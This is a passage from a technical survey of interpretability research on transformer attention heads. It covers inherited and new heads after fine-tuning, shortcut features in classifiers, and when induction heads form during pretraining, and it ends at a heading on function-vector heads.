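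The researchers used path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran Llama-7B on a prompt and on a second prompt with random labels and objects. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first along a single path, for example only into the query of one later head. If the probability of the right answer fell sharply, they added that path to the circuit. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

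The circuit they found works in four steps. Some heads gather information about the clause "The apple is in Box F" at its box label. Others bring that information to the label in the question, and a third group carries it to the last token. A final group uses the information at that token to attend to "apple" and copies the word to the output. The middle two groups mostly carry the object's position in the list. When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer came third, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

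After removing heads that contributed less than 1%, they had a circuit of 72 heads, with a few counted more than once because they work at more than one token position. They then mean-ablated every other head in all four models and kept the feed-forward layers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
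| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the fine-tuned models still use many of the same heads. The circuit recovers 88–89% of the two arithmetic models' accuracy, and the rest must come from components outside it.

When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads that includes 54 of the original 72. Two random selections of these sizes would share about four. They took the larger circuit as a sign that fine-tuning had added components, but a larger circuit was almost guaranteed because they started with 200 candidate heads for Goat-7B and only 90 for Llama-7B. In the original Llama-7B, the 175-head circuit scores 77%, compared with 66% for the 72-head circuit, so the extra heads must have been useful before any fine-tuning.

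They also copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the final group alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The original model can therefore use a fine-tuned head's output directly, so fine-tuning cannot have changed the format of the information much. The experiment does not show that the final group itself improved, because these heads come last and their outputs include any improvement made earlier in the chain.

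This is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit heads, but the researchers examined only finished models, so they could not date any change. They also tested a skill that the fine-tuning did not target, and training directly on the boxes might have changed the circuit more.

### Easy features need less evidence

An inherited head could make a model more likely to adopt a shortcut by making the shortcut's feature easy to use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested the general idea with features rather than heads. It set out to explain why BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, still relies on word overlap. MNLI contains some counterexamples to the word-overlap rule, which favor the better feature of who did what to whom, and other researchers could read that feature from pretrained BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy.

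Their hypothesis was that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract each feature, and on how often the training data shows the spurious feature without the target feature (the one that really determines the label). They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The labels go out in blocks *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts each new one:

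$$\text{MDL} = -\sum_k \sum_{(x,y) \in B_k} \log_2 p_{k-1}(y \mid x)$$

Here *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability from the classifier trained on all blocks before *B*ₖ. In the first block, each label has a probability of 0.5. A label takes one bit to encode if its predicted probability is 0.5, and about 0.015 bits if it is 0.99. If a classifier learns a feature from a few examples, most of the later labels take close to zero bits, so the total is small.

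They first trained a small recurrent network, with no pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, encoding the labels took a similar number of bits for both features, 290 for the target and 360 for the spurious one. The network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without the target feature. When the target was that the first number equalled the last, encoding its labels took about 398,000 bits, more than the 200,000 that random guessing would take, because the classifier overfitted. The network then kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

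They repeated the test with pretrained language models and 20 pairs of grammatical features. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features, while the same sentence with "wounds" has only the spurious one. For each pair, they looked for the smallest share of such counterexamples with which the model could classify almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, models used it even without counterexamples.

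The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a similar competition between features in a large language model. After fine-tuning to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, the model classified new texts by language rather than by whether they were code.

These results fit BERT's behaviour on MNLI, where the shortcut is easy and counterexamples are rare. But Lovering and colleagues measured how much evidence a model needs before it prefers a feature, not the order in which it learns features during training. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. To show this, one would have to change how easily a model can extract word overlap, perhaps by removing the inherited heads before fine-tuning, and see whether the model still adopts the shortcut.

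### New heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that fine-tuning can also produce new heads, and that these matter. They studied models trained to reason through mathematical problems, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They trained it in two ways, saving a checkpoint every 100 updates. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward *R*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group:

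$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The researchers also analysed models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger model R1 by training Qwen models on R1's written reasoning.

To identify new heads, they used two prompts and estimated how much the model's output would change if a given connection carried activations from the second prompt instead of the first. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, dropped weak ones, and treated the remaining components as the circuit. A head counted as new if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. They list 34 new heads for supervised fine-tuning, 32 for distillation, and 19 or 20 for GRPO, depending on the training data.

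Under supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads were present at the first checkpoint, after 100 updates, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads appeared and disappeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training activates heads and removes those that do not improve the reward. But some of the fluctuation may be noise, because a head whose score is near the cut-off would also appear and disappear. The contrast between the two methods was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads after 500 updates.

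The definition of "new" has a bigger problem, because the two circuits come from different text. For the base model, the first prompt contained the opening of an answer in the base model's style, and the second contained an opening in the reasoning model's style. For the trained model, the researchers swapped the two openings. A head could therefore join the circuit because the text had changed, even if training had not altered the head. Two comparisons in which the weights stayed the same show that the prompt alone can have this effect. A distilled 7B model's circuit grew much larger when the researchers left out the marker that opens the reasoning section, and so did Qwen3-8B's when they used the prompt to switch off its thinking mode.

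They tested the new heads in the distilled models by setting the outputs of five to ten of them to zero. For comparison, they also removed heads that appeared only in the base model's circuit. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
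| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

These results weakly support the idea that the new heads are responsible for the reasoning. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. In the smaller model, removing the base-model heads lowered GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the new heads did. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised three of the four scores. In a pilot test with mean ablation, removing five heads of either kind lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

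The heads from supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect when removed. The score fell from 13.3 to 0 on AIME 2024, and from 38.5 on AMC and 56.0 on MATH to about 0.1 or less. But the starting AIME and AMC scores exactly match those of the base model before fine-tuning, so the researchers seem to have removed the heads from the base model. If they did, the base model already needed these heads before the training that supposedly created them.

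The researchers also strengthened and weakened heads found early in GRPO training. Multiplying their activations by 1.3 lowered the base model's AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised its MATH score. Halving the activations had the same effect, which should not happen if the heads simply help on one test and hurt on the other.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference from the entity-tracking result to the task and the training method. That is plausible, since they trained directly on the kind of reasoning they tested. But the two papers' numbers differ less than their conclusions. About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit stayed in it after distillation, compared with three-quarters (54 of 72) in Goat-7B. Goat-7B's circuit also has 121 heads that Llama-7B's lacks, all of which would count as new under Park and colleagues' definition. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that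 the old circuit still accounts for most of the performance, while Park and colleagues emphasise the added heads, and both descriptions could be true of the same model.

Showing that fine-tuning created a head requires finding something the head does after fine-tuning that it did not do before, on the same text. Neither study shows this. The evidence so far favours the view that fine-tuned models inherit their heads, and that fine-tuning changes how much the model relies on each one.

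### Where a shortcut sits in a network

Even an inherited head could be worth removing if it served only a shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tried to find out which parts of an image classifier are responsible for a shortcut. They planted shortcuts in the training images, starting with CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, where they blended a handwritten digit into the top-left corner. The digit was random in the clean version and matched the class in at least 127 of every 128 images in the skewed version. They did the same with the background in photos of birds, and with gender in portraits that the network had to sort by hair colour.

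They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, and trained different blocks on different versions of the data. Suppose the blocks up to some boundary are the front and the remaining blocks are the back. Let *E*(clean, skewed) be the error on clean test images when the front trains on clean data and the back on skewed data. The front's contributions are then

$$\text{encoding} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{skewed}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{skewed})$$

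$$\text{forgetting} = E(\text{skewed}, \text{clean}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{clean})$$

Encoding is large if giving the front clean data keeps the back from adopting the shortcut. Forgetting is large if training the back on clean data cannot repair the damage, because the front has lost the features that really identify the class. The researchers trained the paired networks side by side, with shared blocks and matching batches, so that only the data differed. They moved the boundary between front and back one block at a time to attribute a share of the total damage to each block.

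DeiT-Ti was the only transformer they tested. They fine-tuned it from a version pretrained on ordinary photos. The digit raised DeiT-Ti's error on clean images from 3.4% to 17.5%. The table gives each block's percentage share of the damage.

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding: digit | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Encoding: background | 1.2 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
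| Encoding: gender | 2.0 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| Forgetting: digit | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| Forgetting: background | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 68.6 |
| Forgetting: gender | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 84.7 |

A shortcut can sit late in a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise their results by saying that early blocks encode the spurious feature and later blocks forget the real one. This describes the digit well, but gender takes more processing to recognise, and the network encodes it mostly in block 4. The dataset and the architecture together account for over four-fifths of the variation in where the shortcut is encoded.

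"Forgetting" also overstates what happens here, because the network still has most of the information it needs to recognise the object, but the final linear layer fails to use it. In the digit case, about 80% of the forgetting occurs in that layer. If only that layer were trained on clean images and the other five blocks on skewed ones, the error would be about 6% instead of 17.5%.

Each shortcut depended on more than one block. When the researchers gave clean data to one DeiT-Ti block at a time, the reductions in damage from the digit added up to about 150% of the total, so the blocks' contributions overlap. The measurements helped predict which layers would benefit from a different learning rate or from freezing, explaining between a third and a half of the variation, but they did not predict the effect of changing weight decay. The method works on whole blocks, so it cannot identify a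 particular head to remove.

### A head that attends to text on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for individual spurious heads. Hospital scanners often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier can use that text to learn which hospitals have more sick patients instead of learning what disease looks like. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The study used ViT-Base/16, which cuts each image into 196 patches and has 144 heads, the same number as BERT.

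On the first X-ray they examined, one head, L8H10, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch with stamped text, while no other head put more than 12.4% on any patch. They then compared L8H10's attention to the top-left corner and the centre in 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. In 123 of them, the average corner patch received more than twice as much attention as the average central patch.

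The ratio averaged 57.5 in those 123 images, but this overstates the effect because the centre received almost no attention. The nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention, compared with the 4.6% they would receive if attention were spread evenly.

The head might have responded to something in the corner other than the text, so they removed the text. Covering it with a grey square didn't work as a control because the square itself attracted the head's attention, so they used inpainting, which fills the area with texture from the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images where the head had favoured the corner and stayed the same in the others. The text, or the sharp local contrast it creates, seems to draw the head's attention. They found similar heads in two related models,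 and L8H10 behaved the same way on X-rays from a second collection.

L8H10 is an inherited head. Before fine-tuning, the model had trained only on ImageNet's general images, so it could not have learned that stamped text predicts a diagnosis. After the researchers fine-tuned all its layers on 200 X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before. Because the total rose to 125, they suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the behaviour. Two more images are not enough to support this, especially since the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

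They then removed the head from two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on X-rays. In the first, the diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 images, about equally often where the head had favoured the corner (4.9%) and where it had not (5.2%). In the second, the diagnosis changed in only one image. Removing two more heads from the first classifier doubled the changes to about 10% of images, and they were again no more common where the head had favoured the corner.

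Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal and that removing a few heads therefore cannot expose it. But the classifiers may not use the text. The researchers also chose the two additional heads because their attention was focused, without showing that these heads attend to text. They could have tested whether the classifiers use the text by running them on the inpainted images. If the diagnoses had stayed the same, the text could hardly have been a shortcut for those classifiers.

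### When removing a head does harm

Removing three of BERT's core heads almost eliminated its accuracy on subject-object swaps, probably because a general solution also has to match words between the two sentences. By contrast, a digit in the corner of a photo or a hospital's name on an X-ray doesn't help find the right answer. A general solution doesn't need it, so a model should be able to stop using it without harm.

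A head may still do more than compute that one feature. Removing L8H10 changed 5.2% of diagnoses in images where the head had not favoured the corner, so the classifier also uses the head for something else. Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted changed diagnoses but didn't check whether the new ones were better, so their experiment can't show whether removal helped or harmed the model.

Removing heads can also leave the shortcut in place. With the three heads removed, BERT followed the word-overlap rule more closely than before, and several blocks of DeiT-Ti encoded each planted feature. Training the final layer on clean images, as Tsoy and Konstantinov did, repaired most of the damage in DeiT-Ti without removing any heads. This method requires examples in which the shortcut fails, but so does checking whether removing a head has improved the model.

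## Induction heads in pretraining: when they appear and whether they last

Attention heads that a model keeps through fine-tuning first formed during pretraining. Among these, induction heads have the best-known timing, because researchers have a standard test for them and have applied it to dozens of training runs. They usually appear within the first 2% of pretraining, and they follow a simple rule: when a token appears again, predict the token that followed it last time. If early heads tend to be shortcuts, induction heads should be a clear example. Researchers can also track individual induction heads through the rest of pretraining, and some of the strongest early ones stop being induction heads before it ends.

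### The bump in the loss curve

A language model's loss normally falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and found an exception early in training, when the loss briefly falls more steeply again and leaves a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models do not have this bump.

It coincides with an improvement in in-context learning. The term often means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but Olsson and colleagues use it for something broader: how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They compare the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. The gap was below 0.15 nats before the bump and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training in small and large models alike. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically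 gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.)

The change took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change may be sudden because neither of the two heads in the circuit helps much without the other. The section on solvable models explains the resulting delay.

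Olsson and colleagues also looked at which token predictions changed, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They got worse at "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the models now predicted it again, as we would expect from a copying rule.

The shared timing does not show that one change causes the other. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings fell in the window, but they could not exclude a common cause. For example, a model might learn at this point to use one layer's output in another layer, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that also improve predictions late in the context.

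The causal evidence comes from small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared, at every point from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing the heads from small models with feed-forward layers also clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers are less sure that the heads account for most of it in those models. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

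Ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It does not show that the ability arose because the head formed. The blended-key experiment from the first section is better evidence for that claim, because blending the keys gave one-layer models the missing improvement and made it come earlier in deeper models.

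### Predicting the date from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings largely determine when induction heads emerge: the batch size *B*, which is the number of sequences the model processes per update, and the context length *C*, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They fitted a regression to 35 models and obtained this formula for the number of updates:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

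Each update processes *BC* tokens, so the number of tokens at emergence is

$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates before induction heads appear by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. The model therefore learns more from a larger update, but the gain is less than proportional to the update's size.

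Pythia, a family of public models with many early checkpoints, trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at a time. The formula gives

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{1024^{0.37} \times 2048^{0.62}} \approx 390, \qquad N \approx 390 \times 1024 \times 2048 \approx 0.8 \text{ billion}$$

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts across the 35 models overstates the formula's precision. The researchers fitted the formula to the same 35 models, and both token counts contain the factor *BC*, which is known in advance and varies from about 500 to 2 million. When they predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

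Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their configurations three times each with different random seeds. The table compares the average results, converted from logarithms, with the formula's predictions.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
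| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The worst prediction is off by a factor of 1.6, so 390 updates for Pythia is a rough figure. It is still useful because the observed token counts in the table differ by a factor of 20.

Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads formed. The 35 models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and adding size to the regression gave a coefficient very close to zero. Within the 95% confidence interval, a model ten times larger could still form its heads after anywhere from 26% fewer to 33% more updates. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters and took the larger ones from the Pythia family, in which every model has the same batch size and context length.

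The formula may also fail for very long contexts. In some of the researchers' runs, a longer context seemed to make the heads appear later. They suggest this is because the right earlier token is harder to find among more candidates, but they did not confirm it.

### How much repetition a model needs

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens repeat within the context. Aoyama and colleagues measure this by frequency, the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability, the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In "red fox saw red hen and red fox", three of the eight tokens are repeats (the second and third "red" and the second "fox"), so frequency is 0.375. Only the third "red" is followed by the same token as before, so reliability is one third.

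They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, then fitted a formula for the highest prefix-matching score of any head at the end of training:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472 \ln f + 1.251 \ln r + 2.322)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is frequency, *r* is reliability and σ is the sigmoid function. Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. The predicted score is 0.83 when *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, but only 0.02 when *f* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, although repeated pairs make up 5% of the text in both cases. Copying apparently helps a model little if it is usually wrong.

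This threshold does not hold for natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, average frequency at a context length of 1,024 is 0.46 and average reliability is 0.14. The formula predicts a score of only about 0.1 for these values, yet models trained on that text do form induction heads. One likely reason is that repetition is even in the artificial text, whereas in natural text some passages and words, such as names, repeat far more than others.

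Aoyama and colleagues filtered their web text to vary the share of passages containing repeated pairs. With more repetition, the induction heads developed more strongly, and their prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher. Repetition had no clear effect on when the score began to rise.

### Induction heads come early and attention sinks later

The runs in those experiments lasted a billion tokens, too short to show what happens to induction heads later. In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three public models to the end of pretraining. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks and so uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. Xu lists the training text as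 The Pile for Pythia and DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, for the other two.

Xu examined up to ten checkpoints per model, using sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B occurs once and A occurs again at the end. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50, which means it places at least roughly 16% of its attention on B.

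By this standard, Pythia had two-thirds of its final induction heads after 2% of training, OLMo after 0.3% and OLMoE after 0.8%. These percentages correspond to 6, 10 and 41 billion tokens, respectively, and differ partly because the models' training runs had different total lengths.

Attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, became common much later than induction heads appeared. Xu compares the first checkpoint that has at least three induction heads to the first where half of all heads are sinks.

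| | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

From the last column, Xu concludes that sinks form 10 to 20 times later than induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. The size of the gap depends on the milestone, however. If sinks count as formed once they make up 10% of heads, the gap in OLMoE shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of 2. The true gap in OLMoE could also be larger, because its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and its induction heads may have formed long before that. The separation is clearest in OLMo, where the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after its induction heads had formed.

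This order doesn't fit a simple link between early emergence and shallow behaviour. Attending to the first token regardless of content is simpler than matching and copying a pair, yet most heads acquired it later.

### What happens to the first induction heads

In Xu's models, a head that became a sink remained one at every later checkpoint, but induction heads were less stable. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end. The number of heads in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

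These fractions involve very few heads. Xu's other figures imply that Pythia began with five induction heads, lost three and gained one. OLMoE began with five, lost three and gained two. OLMo began with one and gained two without losing any, so its overlap is low only because it added heads.

Some of the lost heads had been strong. The selectivities of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia, a head that had been almost as selective as the strongest one fell to the threshold. Each model is a single training run, and another run would probably lose different heads.

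Xu then removed the lost heads by setting their outputs to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B. For comparison, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers. The changes are in percentage points.

| Heads removed | What they became | Change at formation | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three lost heads | Sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: all lost heads | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
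| OLMoE: L6.H1 | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10.H2 | Sink | – | −0.3 |

Heads that turned into sinks no longer mattered for induction. L6.H1 still mattered after its attention lost the induction pattern and it became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. Another OLMoE head, L3.H15, was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never showed the induction pattern. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

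Xu infers that finding the earlier copy of A is a step in the induction circuit, and therefore that L6.H1 stayed in the circuit but changed function. This is plausible, but it differs from the two-head circuit in the first section, where the earlier head attends to the previous token. A later head could perhaps use the position of the earlier A to find the token after it. Xu did not trace the connection between the heads, and only OLMoE shows this kind of change.

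The effects at the end of training are also hard to measure. By then the models predicted B only 4–5% of the time, so a 4-point loss removes nearly all of those predictions. One random set of control heads can shift the result by several points, so Xu compared each result with four to eight control sets.

The low final accuracy is a problem for Xu's conclusion that the ability is stable while the heads change. Removing the early heads when they formed lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so both models must have scored at least that much then and got worse on this test afterward. Results may differ on real text, where the models can combine copying with everything else they have learned, but Xu did not test earlier checkpoints on real text.

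This turnover limits what an early checkpoint can reveal about shortcuts. Searching at 1% of training would find most of the final induction heads, but also some that later contribute nothing to induction. A search of the final checkpoint based on attention patterns would miss L6.H1 and L3.H15.

### Four dates for Pythia

Pythia's induction heads emerge at 390 updates according to the formula, but at 3,000 according to Xu's main results. The measurements behind these dates are more consistent than the dates suggest.

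| Updates | Tokens | State of the induction heads in Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 390 | 0.8 billion | Predicted start of the rise in the prefix-matching score |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | Selectivity of 4 in L4.H4, the strongest head at the end of training |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | Selectivity of 125 in the strongest head at that checkpoint |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | Selectivity of 172 in L4.H4, and five heads above 50 |

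Aoyama and colleagues date emergence to the point where the score begins to climb, which comes well before a head passes a high threshold. Xu requires a selectivity of 50. Xu's main set of checkpoints jumps from 512 updates to 3,000, so any head that passed the threshold in between is dated to 3,000. In a separate check of the threshold, Xu examined the model at 1,000 updates, and at least one head was already far above it.

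Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, also place the emergence of induction heads in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens, using a threshold on the prefix-matching score. Most likely, induction heads start to form at or somewhat after 400 updates and are strong by 1,000.

In a table of how early the final heads appear, Xu counts one of Pythia's three as present at 0.5 billion tokens. This conflicts with the figure Xu gives elsewhere of about 6 billion tokens for when the first head passes.

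L4.H4's output began to change before the head became selective. Xu also measured how varied each head's output is across 2,000 test sequences, using the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the output varies. For L4.H4, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when the head did not yet attend to the right token at all. Any attention score would therefore date the head's emergence to after it had started changing.

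### Whether copying is a shortcut

In real text, copying often predicts the next token correctly, but it is also often wrong. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) finds that the right token is the one that followed an earlier matching pair at 31.7% of positions in a training set of 41.7 billion tokens. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, only about 14% of repeated tokens have the same continuation as before at a context length of 1,024, compared with about 54% in The Pile, which contains a wider mix of documents.

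A model that always copied would therefore make many mistakes like the one with "Mrs Potter". But an induction head only raises the probability of one token, and other parts of the model can outweigh it. BERT's word-overlap shortcut caused failures because overlap determined its answers. The copying rule also works on random tokens that the model has never seen together, whereas a shortcut in the sense used here stops working when the data changes. The copying rule does fail on text where earlier pairs poorly predict later ones.

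The ablations by Olsson and colleagues are weaker evidence that induction heads support more general abilities. Their measure of in-context learning counts any improvement in prediction late in a text, including on repeated phrases, so removing heads that copy those phrases would lower it even if nothing else depended on them. Olsson and colleagues argue that the same heads also match similar but not identical patterns. The next section covers more direct evidence, including induction heads that later become function-vector heads.

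*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small task in which a head's role may change as a building-block account predicts. The prompt contains two labels, and a two-layer model has to choose the right one. At first the model chose between them at random. Then induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

The researchers also cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output but left their path to the second layer intact. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. Earlier in training, the direct path had helped reduce the loss, perhaps because the heads used simple associations between tokens. The first layer thus went from helping directly to helping only through later heads. The experiment cut the path for the whole layer at once, so it does not show that any single head changed in this way.

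The need for copying also affects how many induction heads a model develops. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a built-in copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models of the same size, and were better at copying random sequences. Most induction heads in the ordinary models therefore seem to be there for copying, and a model can do without them if another component does the copying.

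### A cost in predicting human readers

Psychologists use language models to predict how long people spend reading each word. They base the prediction on the word's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the word in its context. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. To measure how well a model matches human readers, researchers fit reading times with a regression that uses word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal and see how much the fit improves.

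This improvement grows early in pretraining and later shrinks, even while the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier work on Pythia put the turning point at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it instead depended on when specialised heads form. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changed when induction heads emerged, and the turning point shifted with them. This held in three of four reading-time datasets. The exception, MECO, has known data errors.

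Induction heads could plausibly have this effect. Human readers don't remember exact wording from hundreds of tokens back, so a model that can copy it will predict repeated phrases better than they do.

Attempts to confirm this gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time to check whether removing strong induction heads improved the match with human readers. It did in the smallest Pythia model at 2 billion tokens on one collection, with a correlation of 0.7. In the GPT-2 models, the relationship mostly went the other way, and no correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

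They then prevented the heads from forming by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in P(i)} A_{ij}$$

*P*(*i*) contains the positions that an induction head would attend to from position *i*, and *A* is the attention weight. The researchers computed the penalty on repeated random sequences, with its strength λ set to 0.001 or 0.01. The penalty kept the prefix-matching score close to zero throughout training and also reduced in-context learning. The match with human readers improved in some cases, but it got worse on MECO at both values of λ and on another collection at λ = 0.001. A similar penalty on attention between grammatically related words improved the match more consistently.

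One-layer GPT-2 models provide the strongest evidence against induction heads being the only cause of the decline in models' match with human readers. These models cannot form the two-head circuit, yet their match also peaked and then declined. The match did not decline in a model with no attention layers.

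## From copying to task inference: induction heads and function-vector heads

An induction head can only promote a token that already occurs in the text. But given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, wet: dry, early:", a good language model answers "late", which appears nowhere in the prompt. It has to infer from the examples that the task is to give antonyms. Researchers call the heads that carry this information function-vector heads. They appear well after induction heads in pretraining, and some of them start out as induction heads, so researchers can use them to study directly how a simple early mechanism relates to a more general later one.

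### Scoring a function-vector head

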